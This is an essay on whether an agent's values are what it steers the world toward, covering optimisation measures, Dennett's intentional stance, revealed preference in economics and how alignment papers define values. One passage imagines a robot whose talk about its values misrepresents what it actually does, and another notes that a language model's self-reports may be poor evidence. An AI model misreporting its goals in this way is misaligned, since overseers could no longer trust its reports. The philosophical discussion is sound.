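# Are an agent's values what it steers the world toward? Behaviour, desire and endorsement as accounts of value, and what they mean for AI alignment

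## What it means to ask what someone values

In everyday speech, a person's values are whatever they treat as important, such as health, honesty, a family's livelihood or the survival of a forest. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers need a more exact definition but have not agreed on one. Some look for a person's values in what that person's behaviour tends to bring about. Others take values to be desires. Still others go by what people say matters to them, or would say after thinking it over. These accounts often give the same answer, so the choice between them goes unnoticed, but two cases show how they can differ.

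Every household in a fishing village lives off the same stretch of sea. Each fisher takes as much as they can to feed their family, and after some years there are no fish left. Nobody wanted this. Economists call this a collective-action problem: each person's best choice, given what the others do, leads to an outcome that all of them rank below another they could have reached together. What did the fishers value? Judging by results, they valued an empty sea, or at least something that came with it. Judging by what they wanted, they valued food and income for their households, and probably also wanted the fish to last. If asked what they cared about most, they would very likely have said that the fishery should survive.

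In the other case, two brothers are addicted to smoking and both want to stop. One eventually manages it, while the other fails whenever he tries and smokes for the rest of his life. Judged by results, the brothers have opposite values about smoking, even though the values they express are the same. Their desires are harder to interpret, because an addicted smoker who is trying to quit wants both the next cigarette and to be rid of the habit, and it isn't obvious which of these should count as what he values.

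### The exchange behind the two cases

Both cases come from an April 2022 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, under the question *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* The questioner contrasted people with the systems in classic stories about dangerous AI, such as the machine that fills the world with paperclips. In those stories, the system's reward function (an assignment of numbers to states and actions, whose sum over time the system maximises) directly affects what the system does to the world. In people the link seems much less direct. The brain has reward circuitry, but what people pursue is a mix of learned behaviours, passing goals and situation-specific habits. If someone soon builds an AI with a brain-like design, its effect on the world might be just as loosely tied to its reward, so understanding the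 human case would help.

Steven Byrnes, who was then publishing the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (early 2022, according to LessWrong), replied by asking how to define human values. They might be everything a person wants, desires or prefers, or they might be what the person would say if asked for their deepest values, perhaps given conditions such as enough time to reflect or enough wisdom. He thought most people use the word in the second sense, but he had heard at least a couple of alignment researchers use it for wants.

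He thinks wants are easier to research, because what someone wants is a fairly direct question about the algorithms in the brain. Considered answers are harder to study because a researcher must first do some philosophy to decide which conditions count as proper reflection, then work out what answers a brain that runs on wants would produce under those conditions.

A commenter in the thread proposed a third account, in which people value whatever features of the world they “tend to optimize towards”. The commenter saw this as connected to the other two accounts, since people's wants and considered views, together with the facts about how people act on them, would produce a pattern in outcomes. Explaining that pattern would also take some sociology, because people mostly change the world on a large scale by acting in groups.

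The fishers and the brothers then came up in two follow-up questions. Do humans value fishing the stock to extinction or preserving it? Do the brothers have similar or opposite values about smoking? The first question is about the difference between what a group brings about and what any of its members wants, while the second is about the difference between what one person wants and what he manages to do.

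The proposer conceded that "values" might be a poor name for the pattern in outcomes, since in both cases "human values" seemed to fit better with what people say they want. But the proposer still thought the divergence between the two was interesting and perhaps morally significant, and gave examples. The net effect of what people do may often be to help them and their kin reproduce, because evolution shaped short-term wants that lead there, even if people don't want this from day to day and wouldn't name it as their ultimate value. Many Western countries value religious tolerance, but on the proposer's admittedly simplified account, the parties to the old religious conflicts wanted to crush each other, and tolerance emerged as a way out. People who have to cope with a harsh environment may come to prize toughness and continue to prize it when life gets more comfortable.

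The reproduction example seems the weakest of these. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it is unclear why people should accept it as a value of their own. Tolerance is more interesting because it challenges the idea of considered answers. Someone in a religious war could reflect on their deepest values for a very long time without arriving at tolerance, if getting there required years of living beside opponents who would not go away. The proposer concluded roughly that the correct way to extrapolate a person's values might include interactions with other people and the world, some of which the person would not have endorsed beforehand.

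Quintin Pope, who had also answered the original question, was wary of defining the word at all. He thought people seemed fundamentally confused about the topic, and he worried that a specific definition written while they were confused would guide their thinking in ways they neither expected nor wanted. He kept his own working notion deliberately vague, taking values to be whatever goes on in the mind that makes one possible future look better or worse than another. The proposer agreed with him about holding off on a specific definition.

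By October 2022 Pope had developed a firmer account with Alex Turner. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes their theory, in which values are influences on decision-making that past rewards have formed and certain contexts activate. For example, when someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that led to the joke gain influence over what the person does in similar situations later. Because the theory is about inner causes of action, it treats values as a kind of want, although it makes wants much more fragmented and tied to particular situations than the word usually suggests.

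### World states, preferences and utility

A *world state* is a complete description of how things are at a time, including every fish in the sea, every boat, and the condition of each brother's lungs. Nobody could write one out, so people can only talk about a *property* of world states, a feature that many of them share, such as "the fishery is healthy".

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. Part of the dispute is whether this ranking is a pattern of choice, a feeling or a judgement. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a smoker prefers no cigarettes to five a day, and five a day to twenty. The function could assign these outcomes 3, 2 and 1 or, if only the order matters, 100, 7 and 1.

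For the brother who never quits, a utility function based on what he tells his doctor ranks smoking no cigarettes highest, while one based on what he buys ranks smoking twenty a day highest. Both functions are mathematically sound. The formalism requires a ranking but doesn't determine which evidence to base it on.

There are three rival accounts of what an agent's values are. On the *steering account*, which generalises the proposal from LessWrong, they are the properties of the world states that the agent tends to optimise toward. An older, similar idea in economics is *revealed preference*, a preference that an observer attributes to people based on what they choose from the available options. On the *desire account*, an agent's values are its wants, the inner states that combine with beliefs to produce action. For example, a fisher puts out to sea because they want to feed their family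 and believe there are fish to catch. On the *endorsement account*, an agent's values are what it says it values, or would say after suitable reflection.

### Why AI alignment needs an answer

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, which requires some way to identify those values. An AI system might, for example, plan the village's fishing. If its designers infer the villagers' values from the results of past fishing, the system will help them find the last shoals sooner. It may do much the same if it serves what each fisher wants that morning. If it serves what the fishers would say they value on reflection, it may propose a quota and hold a fisher to it even when that fisher badly wants to break it, which some people would regard as help and others as interference.

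The same choice arises when people ask what an AI system values. Developers train a language model on human text and then train it further to answer in certain ways, so its statements about its own values may be poor evidence. An account based on behaviour is appealing here because it doesn't rely on those statements.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied how alignment research handles this question in practice. They started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) and *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They then found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four. They sorted them by citation count, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94, partly because of how much they had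 time to read.

Two of the five annotators scored each paper on 13 questions, each with two possible answers and a "not applicable" option for unclear cases. The questions included whether the paper defines or describes value, whether it treats value as one thing or several, as measurable or not, and as fixed or changing, and whether it equates values with preferences, which researchers measure from people's decisions, or with principles, such as truth or human rights. Smart and colleagues added the question about definitions after a first pass, because they had assumed that papers about value alignment would discuss values and found that few did.

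The table shows their main results and two measures of how much the annotators agreed. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators gave the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Finding of Smart and colleagues | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
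| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

Roughly 74 of the 94 papers aim to align a system with values without explaining what values are. Only 9% base values on principles, and 91% name no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. Many papers use “values”, “preferences” and “intentions” interchangeably.

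Some of these numbers are less reliable than others. The annotators disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a paper defines value. That is a lot for a seemingly simple question, and it suggests that they had different ideas of what counts as a definition. The result on preferences is firmer. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the 15 rows of their own table average about 70%; perhaps they calculated the higher figure after talking through their disagreements. Their figures on human raters are also inconsistent. They report that 29 papers gave the number of raters, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers are the remaining 23%, about 126 papers had human raters, but the whole sample was only 94 papers.

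The sampling matters more. Three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. They belong to a line of work in which people compare pairs of outputs, and researchers fit a reward function to the comparisons, then train the system to produce outputs with a high reward. Papers that cite this work will tend to use preferences, because the method depends on them. Smart and colleagues acknowledge this for utility maximisation, which they call unsurprising given how the method works. The 82%, which comes from a sample ending in 2024, therefore describes work that builds on one very successful technique better than it describes everyone who writes about alignment.

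Some researchers also leave values undefined on purpose. Burns and colleagues (2023), quoted by Smart and colleagues, explicitly assume that nobody has to solve the philosophy of human values before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. This assumption is defensible because engineers have to get a system to adopt a goal and keep it however "values" is defined, and some outcomes are bad on every account of value. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense.

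A paper that treats values as preferences has not yet chosen among the three accounts. The rubric contrasts preferences with principles and has no separate category for wants. When a rater chooses one of two chatbot replies, the click looks like a revealed preference. But the training data contain the same click whether the rater chose a reply they liked or one they found dull but judged more honest and would defend if asked.

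## Values as what an agent steers the world toward

On the steering account, the rater's values depend on the pattern across hundreds of clicks, and an observer doesn't need to know why the rater chose one reply over the other. If the rater chooses honest replies more often on every topic, and still does when the dishonest ones get funnier, then honesty is one of the things the rater steers toward, whether or not the rater enjoys it.

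This lets us apply the account to things nobody can interview. If someone moves a sleeping dog a few inches, the dog still finds its water bowl when it wakes up. A chess program protects its queen against opponents it has never played. A company may keep its prices just below a rival's through several changes of management, although it has no single mind to examine. The same kind of observation works for all three and supports predictions. If the rival cuts its prices, for example, the company probably will too.

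The account also counts effects that people neither intend nor report as part of their values. The commenter who proposed it in *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* had in mind self-reproduction and the rise of religious tolerance. The commenter wondered whether the correct definition of a person's values might be the reproduction of themselves and of the whole ecology in which their behaviour makes sense, an answer hardly anyone would give in a survey. Likewise, neither side in a religious war would mention tolerance to a historian who interviewed them, but a historian who watched how such wars tend to end might predict it.

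All of this depends on the phrase "optimise toward". Rivers run to the sea, and few people think the sea is what rivers value.

### Targets, basins and disturbances

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* physically, as one that tends to end up in a small set of configurations (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that does the work and the thing it works on.

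Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by searching for the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts with a guess of 1, where the slope of this function is −4, and moves the guess downhill by a thousandth of the slope's size, to 1.004. It repeats this until the slope is almost zero. If someone changes the guess to 5 halfway through, the program works its way back and prints the same answer, 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

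Flint takes the basin here to be every number the computer can store, but the actual basin is smaller. With the code in the essay, a guess of −1 leads to −1.414, a guess of 0 stops the program because the slope there is zero, and a guess of 100 overshoots further at every step. This doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint insists that every basin has an edge.

People can form such systems too. Flint imagines a building team in a sealed chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to build. If someone takes down a wall at night, the team rebuilds it the next day.

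The table gives Flint's verdicts on simpler and stranger cases.

| System | What happens | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a steep valley | Rolls to the bottom again after a push | Yes, weakly |
| The same ball, with a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom | Gets there even if someone puts up a barrier | Yes, more strongly |
| Tree | Grows back toward full size, even from a stump | Yes |
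| Billiard balls in motion | Come to rest somewhere else if someone moves one | No |
| Satellite | Stays in its new orbit after a nudge | No |
| Water in a capped bottle | A molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in | No |
| The whole universe | Drifts into disorder, but nearly all its possible configurations are disordered already | No, or only extremely weakly |

The verdict on the satellite is less settled than it looks, because Flint later uses the satellite to illustrate a system that loops forever through its target set. The other verdicts seem right to me for optimisation, but a ball doesn't value the bottom of a valley, so they are too permissive for values.

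Two of Flint's further measures help narrow the class of optimising systems. *Duality* is how far an observer can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. This is easy for a robot that moves a vase and impossible for a tree. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would give the system a new target. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it put the vase on a different shelf, but no tiny change will make the ball roll somewhere else. Flint cautiously suggests that systems people can redirect in this way may be close to what they mean by agents.

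The steering account needs some restriction of this kind because it assigns values to an agent, while Flint's definition assigns targets to whole systems. Daniel Filan raised the problem with the example of a liver. A person who is trying to get rich needs a liver to do it, which raises the question of whether the liver is optimising for money. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that there is often no answer to which part does the optimising. This reply addresses the liver example, but it makes it hard to work out what one fisher values, since the stable end state of the whole system of village and sea may be an empty sea.

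### Optimisation in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) takes a different approach and asks how small a target the agent has hit. First rank all the possible states from best to worst by the agent's preferences. Then count the states that are at least as good as the one the agent reached, and divide the total number of states by that count. The base-two logarithm of the result is the agent's optimisation power in bits:

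bits = log₂ (all states ÷ states at least as good as the outcome)

An agent that reaches a state in the best 1/1,024 of possible states has exerted log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes, which counts as 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good and log₂(8/2) = 2.

The measure can only be applied once we know how the agent ranks the outcomes. Suppose a house has ten light switches, which gives 1,024 possible arrangements, and someone goes to bed with all ten off. If they prefer as few lights on as possible, no other arrangement is as good, and the measure gives 10 bits. If they only care that the porch light is off, half the arrangements are equally good, and it gives 1 bit. If they like as much light as possible, every arrangement is at least as good as this one, and it gives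 0. The lights are in the same state in all three cases, so the measure can't reveal which direction someone is steering in, only how strongly they are steering once the direction is known.

It also needs a baseline. If a power cut has already put all the lights out, the agent can't be credited with the darkness. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrated this with the example that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argued that working out the right baseline is most of the problem.

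To find the ranking, Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer what the mind wants and how powerful it is, then using both to predict the rest. The predictions have to improve enough to justify the added complexity of assuming a mind with unknown wants. If thirty coin flips give a random-looking string, an observer could always claim that a mind wanted that string, but the claim wouldn't help predict the next thirty flips. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is a shorter description than any story about what the coin wants.

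The behaviour used to infer a ranking should be kept separate from the behaviour used to test it. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* warned that it “gets a bit circular” to define a utility function from a system's typical behaviour and then score that behaviour against it. In the house with ten switches, an observer could avoid this by inferring the ranking from last month's evenings and testing it on this month's.

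A high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* noted that if any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence that there is no optimiser, even though it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising without one.

An observer can start Flint's test without a ranking of configurations, by disturbing the system and watching where it goes. The observer still needs some way to count configurations, or "small target set" has no meaning, and the test only roughly divides them into the target and everything else. *Values*, a page of notes on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), explains why that isn't enough for choices under uncertainty. Suppose an agent can go left, which changes nothing, or right, which might turn out well or badly. It can't decide if it knows only which outcomes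 are better. It also needs to know how much better they are and how likely, and an observer who wants to learn how much better the agent considers them has to watch which gambles it takes or refuses.

### Dennett's defence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that an agent's beliefs and desires are whatever the most predictive interpretation of it contains, and that nothing further inside the head has to confirm them. On this view, the goals that best predict an agent's behaviour are what it really wants, rather than just a handy description.

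He starts with three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, people use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, they assume it will work as designed, so they can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

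In Dennett's example, Mrs Gardner answers the phone and tells someone to drive carefully and pick up some wine, because the boss is coming to dinner. A human listener predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian with a perfect knowledge of physics could make the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

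Robert Nozick asked whether people would still count as believers to Martians who could predict them by physics alone. Dennett replied that these Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements and tones of voice, and the market will respond the same way. This resembles Flint's criterion, because in both cases the evidence for a goal is that the result stays the same when the details change.

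A lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett argues that attributing these beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would stay put. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he held that something counts as an intentional system only relative to how a person sets about predicting and explaining what it does. By 1981 he was stressing that, although people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, whether it works is an objective fact. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this to AI and suggests asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, instead of whether it is one.

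Dennett's work supports the steering account, but not in its simplest form, because his method assigns desires and beliefs together. A fisher who keeps casting nets in the wrong bay reliably brings about empty nets, so anyone who went by results alone would get the fisher's aim wrong. The steering account can handle this case by also testing how the agent responds to new information, for example by telling the fisher where the fish are and seeing whether the boat moves. It then becomes an account of what agents would bring about if they knew more, which is closer to the desire account.

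Dennett also admits the method sometimes gives no clear answer, for instance when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. He thinks there may be no fact in such cases about exactly what the person believes or wants. The brother who keeps failing to quit smoking could be such a case.

### Side effects

People constantly turn food into waste heat, but nobody counts this among their values. Yudkowsky treats such by-products as unavoidable. If the world's survival depends on a switch, forcing it into the right position means moving some disorder elsewhere, perhaps by sending a single photon into space. People care about the switch but not the photon. An observer who doesn't yet know what they care about sees two equally reliable effects.

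A natural test of whether an agent steers toward an effect is to remove the effect and see whether the agent restores it. If someone removes a wall from a house under construction, the builders replace it. People also warm a room with their bodies, but if an open window lets that heat out, they don't exercise to replace it unless they feel cold, and then a heater would work just as well.

This test needs refining, because some by-products return without anyone trying to restore them. If someone airs a crowded room and then shuts the window, the people inside warm it up again. On Flint's definition, the warm room seems to count as a target, because the system reaches a narrow range of temperatures from many starting points. A better test is whether the agent changes its methods to get the effect back when the usual route is blocked. Flint's robot lifts the ball over a barrier that would stop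 a ball moved only by gravity. A hungry person whose local shop has closed goes to another one, but nobody looks for another way to produce waste heat.

That version separates most aims from most by-products, but some cases remain hard. Builders also replace stolen scaffolding, although they want it only for building the house, so the observer has to check whether they would still replace it once the house is finished. Other losses can't be reversed. A person who does nothing about an extinct bird may have valued it a great deal, and the only evidence would be what they did before it died out.

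The smoker is an even harder case. If someone throws away his cigarettes, he buys more, and if an attempt to quit fails, he eventually tries again. Both patterns pass the test, and if the more robust pattern shows what he values most, that is smoking. I don't think that answer is satisfactory, though a defender could say that it correctly predicts what he will do.

The test does distinguish between the commenter's own examples. Reproduction is a weak candidate for a value, because many people who could have more children use contraception to avoid having them, and evolution's past success doesn't make them compensate. During a religious war, neither side would have restored tolerance, but once people have lived with it for generations, many of them will vote, protest or go to court to keep it. On the steering account, tolerance then becomes one of their values, even if none of them ever decided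 to adopt it.

### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough on camera. Anyone watching would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. But if a grey projector casts a blue hologram in front of it, the robot shoots the hologram every time and ignores the projector. With a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it starts shooting yellow things and makes no attempt to remove the lens.

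Alexander then imagines giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence, which can learn about the robot only by watching what it does. The module may well conclude that the robot's purpose is to eliminate blue, and feel horrified when the lens goes on, but the laser keeps firing as before. Alexander calls the robot a “behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer”. Whoever built it may have had a goal, such as attacking terrorists in blue uniforms, but the program doesn't contain that goal.

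One reply is that the robot does steer, but only within a small basin of conditions. With solid objects and a clean lens, if blue things are added, the robot shoots more and their number falls. The hologram and the lens lie outside that basin. Alexander anticipates a version of this reply, that the robot minimises whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except for holograms, but he regards this as fitting a curve too closely to the data.

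I think the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a better reply in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). His unity condition allows people to ascribe wants only where doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus triggers one movement, so we don't need to say that the creature wants food. Another animal might get food by digging, chasing or waiting, in response to quite different sights and smells. These situations share only the fact that the animal can do something in them to get food, so the description has to mention food. Alexander's robot is like the sea creature, because "shoots whatever registers as blue" covers everything it does.

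The unity condition also excludes simple thermostats. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, points out that "its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70" could replace "it tries to keep the room near 68 degrees" with nothing lost. Dennett is willing to say, for the sake of argument, that a thermostat has a few beliefs, but he notes that the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines improving it until it can see people shivering, buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to describe the device as controlling anything but a room's warmth. Bennett's condition would probably then count it as having a goal too, since no single trigger explains what it does.

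So the steering account can deal with Alexander's robot if it adopts Bennett's condition. But then results alone no longer determine what an agent values. The observer also has to know how many different routes lead to the result, and from what starting points.

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, proposed a more troublesome variant in the comments: a robot that behaves identically to the first but has an internal goal. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. He asked what this robot wants, given that the world isn't a grid. On the steering account, two robots that would behave identically in every possible situation have the same values, or neither has any. Many people will feel that the second robot has something the first lacks, which gives them a reason to prefer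 the desire account.

Another commenter imagined that Dai's robot could talk. When someone asks it what it wants, it talks about making babies happy and rescuing a grandmother from a burning building. In an earlier version of the same idea, it gives a thoughtful speech about consulting a wiser version of itself and then goes straight back to shooting blue things, so the speech is a poor guide to whether it will shoot a person in a blue coat.

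### Promises and histories

A world state describes how things are at one time, but some values seem to concern how things came about. Suppose Ana borrows money and promises to pay it back by Friday. In one version she does. In another she decides not to, but a bank error moves the same sum to the lender. On Friday evening the balances are the same, although Ana has kept her promise only in the first version. The two world states still differ slightly, because they include Ana's memory of what she did. But people who value keeping promises don't think that breaking one becomes harmless once everyone has forgotten.

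The obvious fix is to define a state to include everything that has happened up to that point. Many states then share the property "Ana kept her promise", and Ana can steer toward it as she would toward any other property.

The danger is that this approach can fit any behaviour. *Defining optimization*, from the same notes as *Values*, points out that whatever a system does, someone can say that this exact outcome was its target, and that any series of choices maximises some utility function. For a utility function over histories, one can simply assign 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to every other. By that standard, billiard balls aim at the precise path they take. Anyone who makes ten yes-or-no choices picks out one history from 1,024, and if that history ranks first, they have exerted 10 bits of optimisation, even if they chose by tossing a coin.

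The notes don't present this as a serious challenge, although they say a good definition should clear it up. Most of the problem seems to go away if a description of someone's values has to predict what they will do in new situations. "Ana keeps her promises" is short, and it implies that if her bus doesn't come when she next has a promise to keep, she will walk or call a taxi. A list of everything she has done so far fits her past behaviour equally well but doesn't imply anything about what she will do without the bus. Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from choices, and they use consistency tests to guard against it.

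Even a description that predicts well faces another difficulty. If the property Ana values is that people keep their promises, she ought to break one of hers whenever this would get two other people to keep theirs. Many people who take promises seriously would refuse. If Ana would too, the property must be that Ana keeps Ana's promises. If she also won't break one today to keep two next month, the property must also specify the time. Each amendment still has content, because Ana could fail to live up to it. But the description is now almost entirely about how she acts and has little to do with the kind of world she is trying to bring about. A rule of conduct describes values like this one more simply, and restating it as a target adds little.

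## Revealed preference in economics

An observer who picks a goal after seeing what someone did can explain any series of choices. Economists limit this freedom by recording what else the person could have chosen each time, which for purchases depends on prices and income, and checking whether the choices are consistent with each other.

### Demand theory from choices alone

By the 1930s most economists explained demand with ordinal utility theory, in which a consumer ranks all possible bundles of goods and buys the highest-ranked one they can afford. Nobody could observe this ranking. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid the theory of “the last vestiges of utility analysis”. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) attributes this to a widespread view that utility could not be measured, which Samuelson took to mean that economics had shaky foundations.

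Samuelson replaced the ranking with a condition on purchases, now called the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If someone buys bundle A when they could have afforded a different bundle B, they may buy B only when they cannot afford A.

The weak axiom has consequences for demand that can be derived without reference to utility. Suppose the price of bread rises and a household gets just enough extra money to afford its old basket. If it spends that same total on a different basket, the weak axiom implies that it couldn't have afforded the new basket before. So the new basket cost more than the old one at the old prices and costs the same at the new ones. Since only the price of bread has changed, and it went up, the new basket must contain less bread.

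Here is a small example of failure. A shopper has 8 to spend on rice and beans. In the first week rice costs 1 and beans cost 2 per unit, and the shopper buys 2 units of rice and 3 of beans. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 3 units of rice and 2 of beans. Each purchase costs the full 8, but in each week the other week's bundle would have cost only 7.

In the first week, the shopper could have bought (3,2) and spent the remaining 1 on more rice. Anyone who always prefers more of each good and chose (2,3) instead must rank (2,3) above (3,2). By the same reasoning, the second week's purchase implies the opposite ranking, so no utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits both purchases.

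The weak axiom compares two bundles at a time, which isn't always enough. The graduate textbook *Microeconomic Theory* (Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, 1995) gives an example with three goods and, again, a budget of 8.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of first bundle | Cost of second bundle | Cost of third bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,2) | First: (1,2,2) | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| (2,2,1) | Second: (2,1,2) | 8 | 8 | 9 |
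| (1,2,2) | Third: (2,2,1) | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose a shopper chooses the first of three bundles of goods over the third, the third over the second, and the second over the first. No two of these choices conflict, but together they form a circle. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out circles of any length with what became known as the *strong axiom*. His axiom captures everything that ordinal utility theory implies about demand, which Samuelson's weak axiom does not.

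The strong axiom is slightly too strict, since the shopper in the table might like all three bundles equally. Hal Varian's *generalised axiom* (1982) allows for such ties. Bundle A counts as revealed preferred to bundle B if B cost no more than A when the person bought A, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from A to B. The axiom requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, then A did not cost less than B when the person bought B. The shopper with the rice and beans fails this test, but the shopper in the table passes because every step in the circle is between bundles that cost exactly 8.

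### What a pass licenses

Sydney Afriat had proved the central result in 1967, in equivalent terms. A finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function exists that every purchase maximises within its budget. (Concave means roughly that extra units add less and less.) His proof also shows how to build one. For each purchase i, at prices pᵢ and with bundle xᵢ, find a utility level uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, the value of a little more money at that point, such that for every pair of purchases

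uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ)

The right-hand side is the extra money that bundle i would have cost when the person bought bundle j, converted into utility. Bundle i can be better than bundle j by at most that amount, because otherwise the person should have bought something closer to bundle i.

Suppose the shopper with the rice and beans had bought (6,1) in the first week and (1,6) in the second. Each bundle would have cost 13 in the other week, so neither choice reveals anything about the other, and the shopper passes. With r for rice and b for beans, both of these functions fit:

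- U = the smaller of r + 2b and 2r + b + 3
- V = the smaller of r + 2b + 3 and 2r + b

Under U, (6,1) has a value of 8 and (1,6) has a value of 11. Under V, these values are swapped. Each purchase is the best available under both functions, but the shopper prefers (1,6) under U and (6,1) under V.

The theorem establishes only that someone who passes the test behaves as a maximiser of some utility function would. It doesn't show that the person has such a function in mind, that only one function fits their choices, or that the best-fitting one measures how well their life is going. The test can also be impossible to fail. If prices stay the same while a shopper's income doubles, and the shopper spends all of it each time, nothing they buy on the two visits can violate the axiom.

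Economists need further assumptions to predict new choices. They typically pick a family of utility functions, estimate its parameters from observed choices, and use the result to predict what people would choose from other budgets. Samuelson's programme set out to eliminate utility functions, but it thus ended up supplying methods for constructing them. The economist Stanley Wong later criticised Samuelson for this, because by 1950 Samuelson was treating the equivalence of revealed preference theory and utility theory as a vindication.

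### A test on Dutch households

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, participants picked a point on a line, which determined how many tokens went into each of two accounts. The slope of the line set the relative price of tokens in the two accounts. At the end, a computer picked one round at random and paid out one of its two accounts, with equal probability.

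A single slip in 25 choices is enough to fail the test, so Choi and colleagues used a measure of how badly people fail, also due to Afriat. It is the largest fraction by which every budget can be multiplied so that no contradictions remain. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The shopper who bought (2,3) and then (3,2) scores 7/8, or 0.875, because cutting the budgets from 8 to 7 removes the contradiction.

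The Dutch average was 0.881, so the typical participant was about as inconsistent as that shopper. This can be read to mean that people behaved as if they wasted up to 12% of their money. Scores varied a lot, and people with more education or income tended to score higher. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, even after Choi and colleagues controlled for income, education and other differences. They interpret consistency as a kind of decision-making ability. The link to wealth makes that plausible, but something they didn't measure could cause both.

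Consistent choices can also be foolish. The two accounts were equally likely to pay, but a participant who put every token in the first account on every round would score 1 for consistency, even if the second account sometimes offered twice as many tokens. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues also ran a stricter check that treats the accounts as interchangeable. This check assumes that participants cared about the money and not about which account it came from, which consistency alone does not require.

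### The case for leaving psychology out

The best-known defence of a purely choice-based economics is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), written when other economists were starting to use brain scans. They accept that economists can take ideas from psychology, but object to using psychological evidence to confirm or refute an economic model, because they think a model's content is what it implies about choices. On this view, a theory inspired by neuroscience adds something only if it predicts different choices, and economists can then test it on choices without the brain data. Similarly, they can learn how risk-averse someone is from the gambles that person accepts, but not from a medical examination.

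Gul and Pesendorfer also object to economists using measurements of happiness to say that people should have chosen differently, which they call social activism. Standard welfare economics instead takes people's preferences as given and judges institutions by how well they serve those preferences.

Econlib (2006) accepted that fields with different subjects can't contradict each other, but complained that Gul and Pesendorfer came close to making economics a separate subject by definition. The economist Noah Smith raised a more specific objection in his Noahpinion blog post *“The Case for Mindless Economics”, 10 years on* (2015). Over long periods, stock market returns are slightly predictable. Some economists attribute this to changes in how willing investors are to bear risk, and others to irrational expectations. In the standard formula, a share's price is the expected value of m times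 x, where m depends on utility and x on what the share will pay. Either factor could have moved the price, so prices alone can't show which explanation is right, but asking investors what they expect might.

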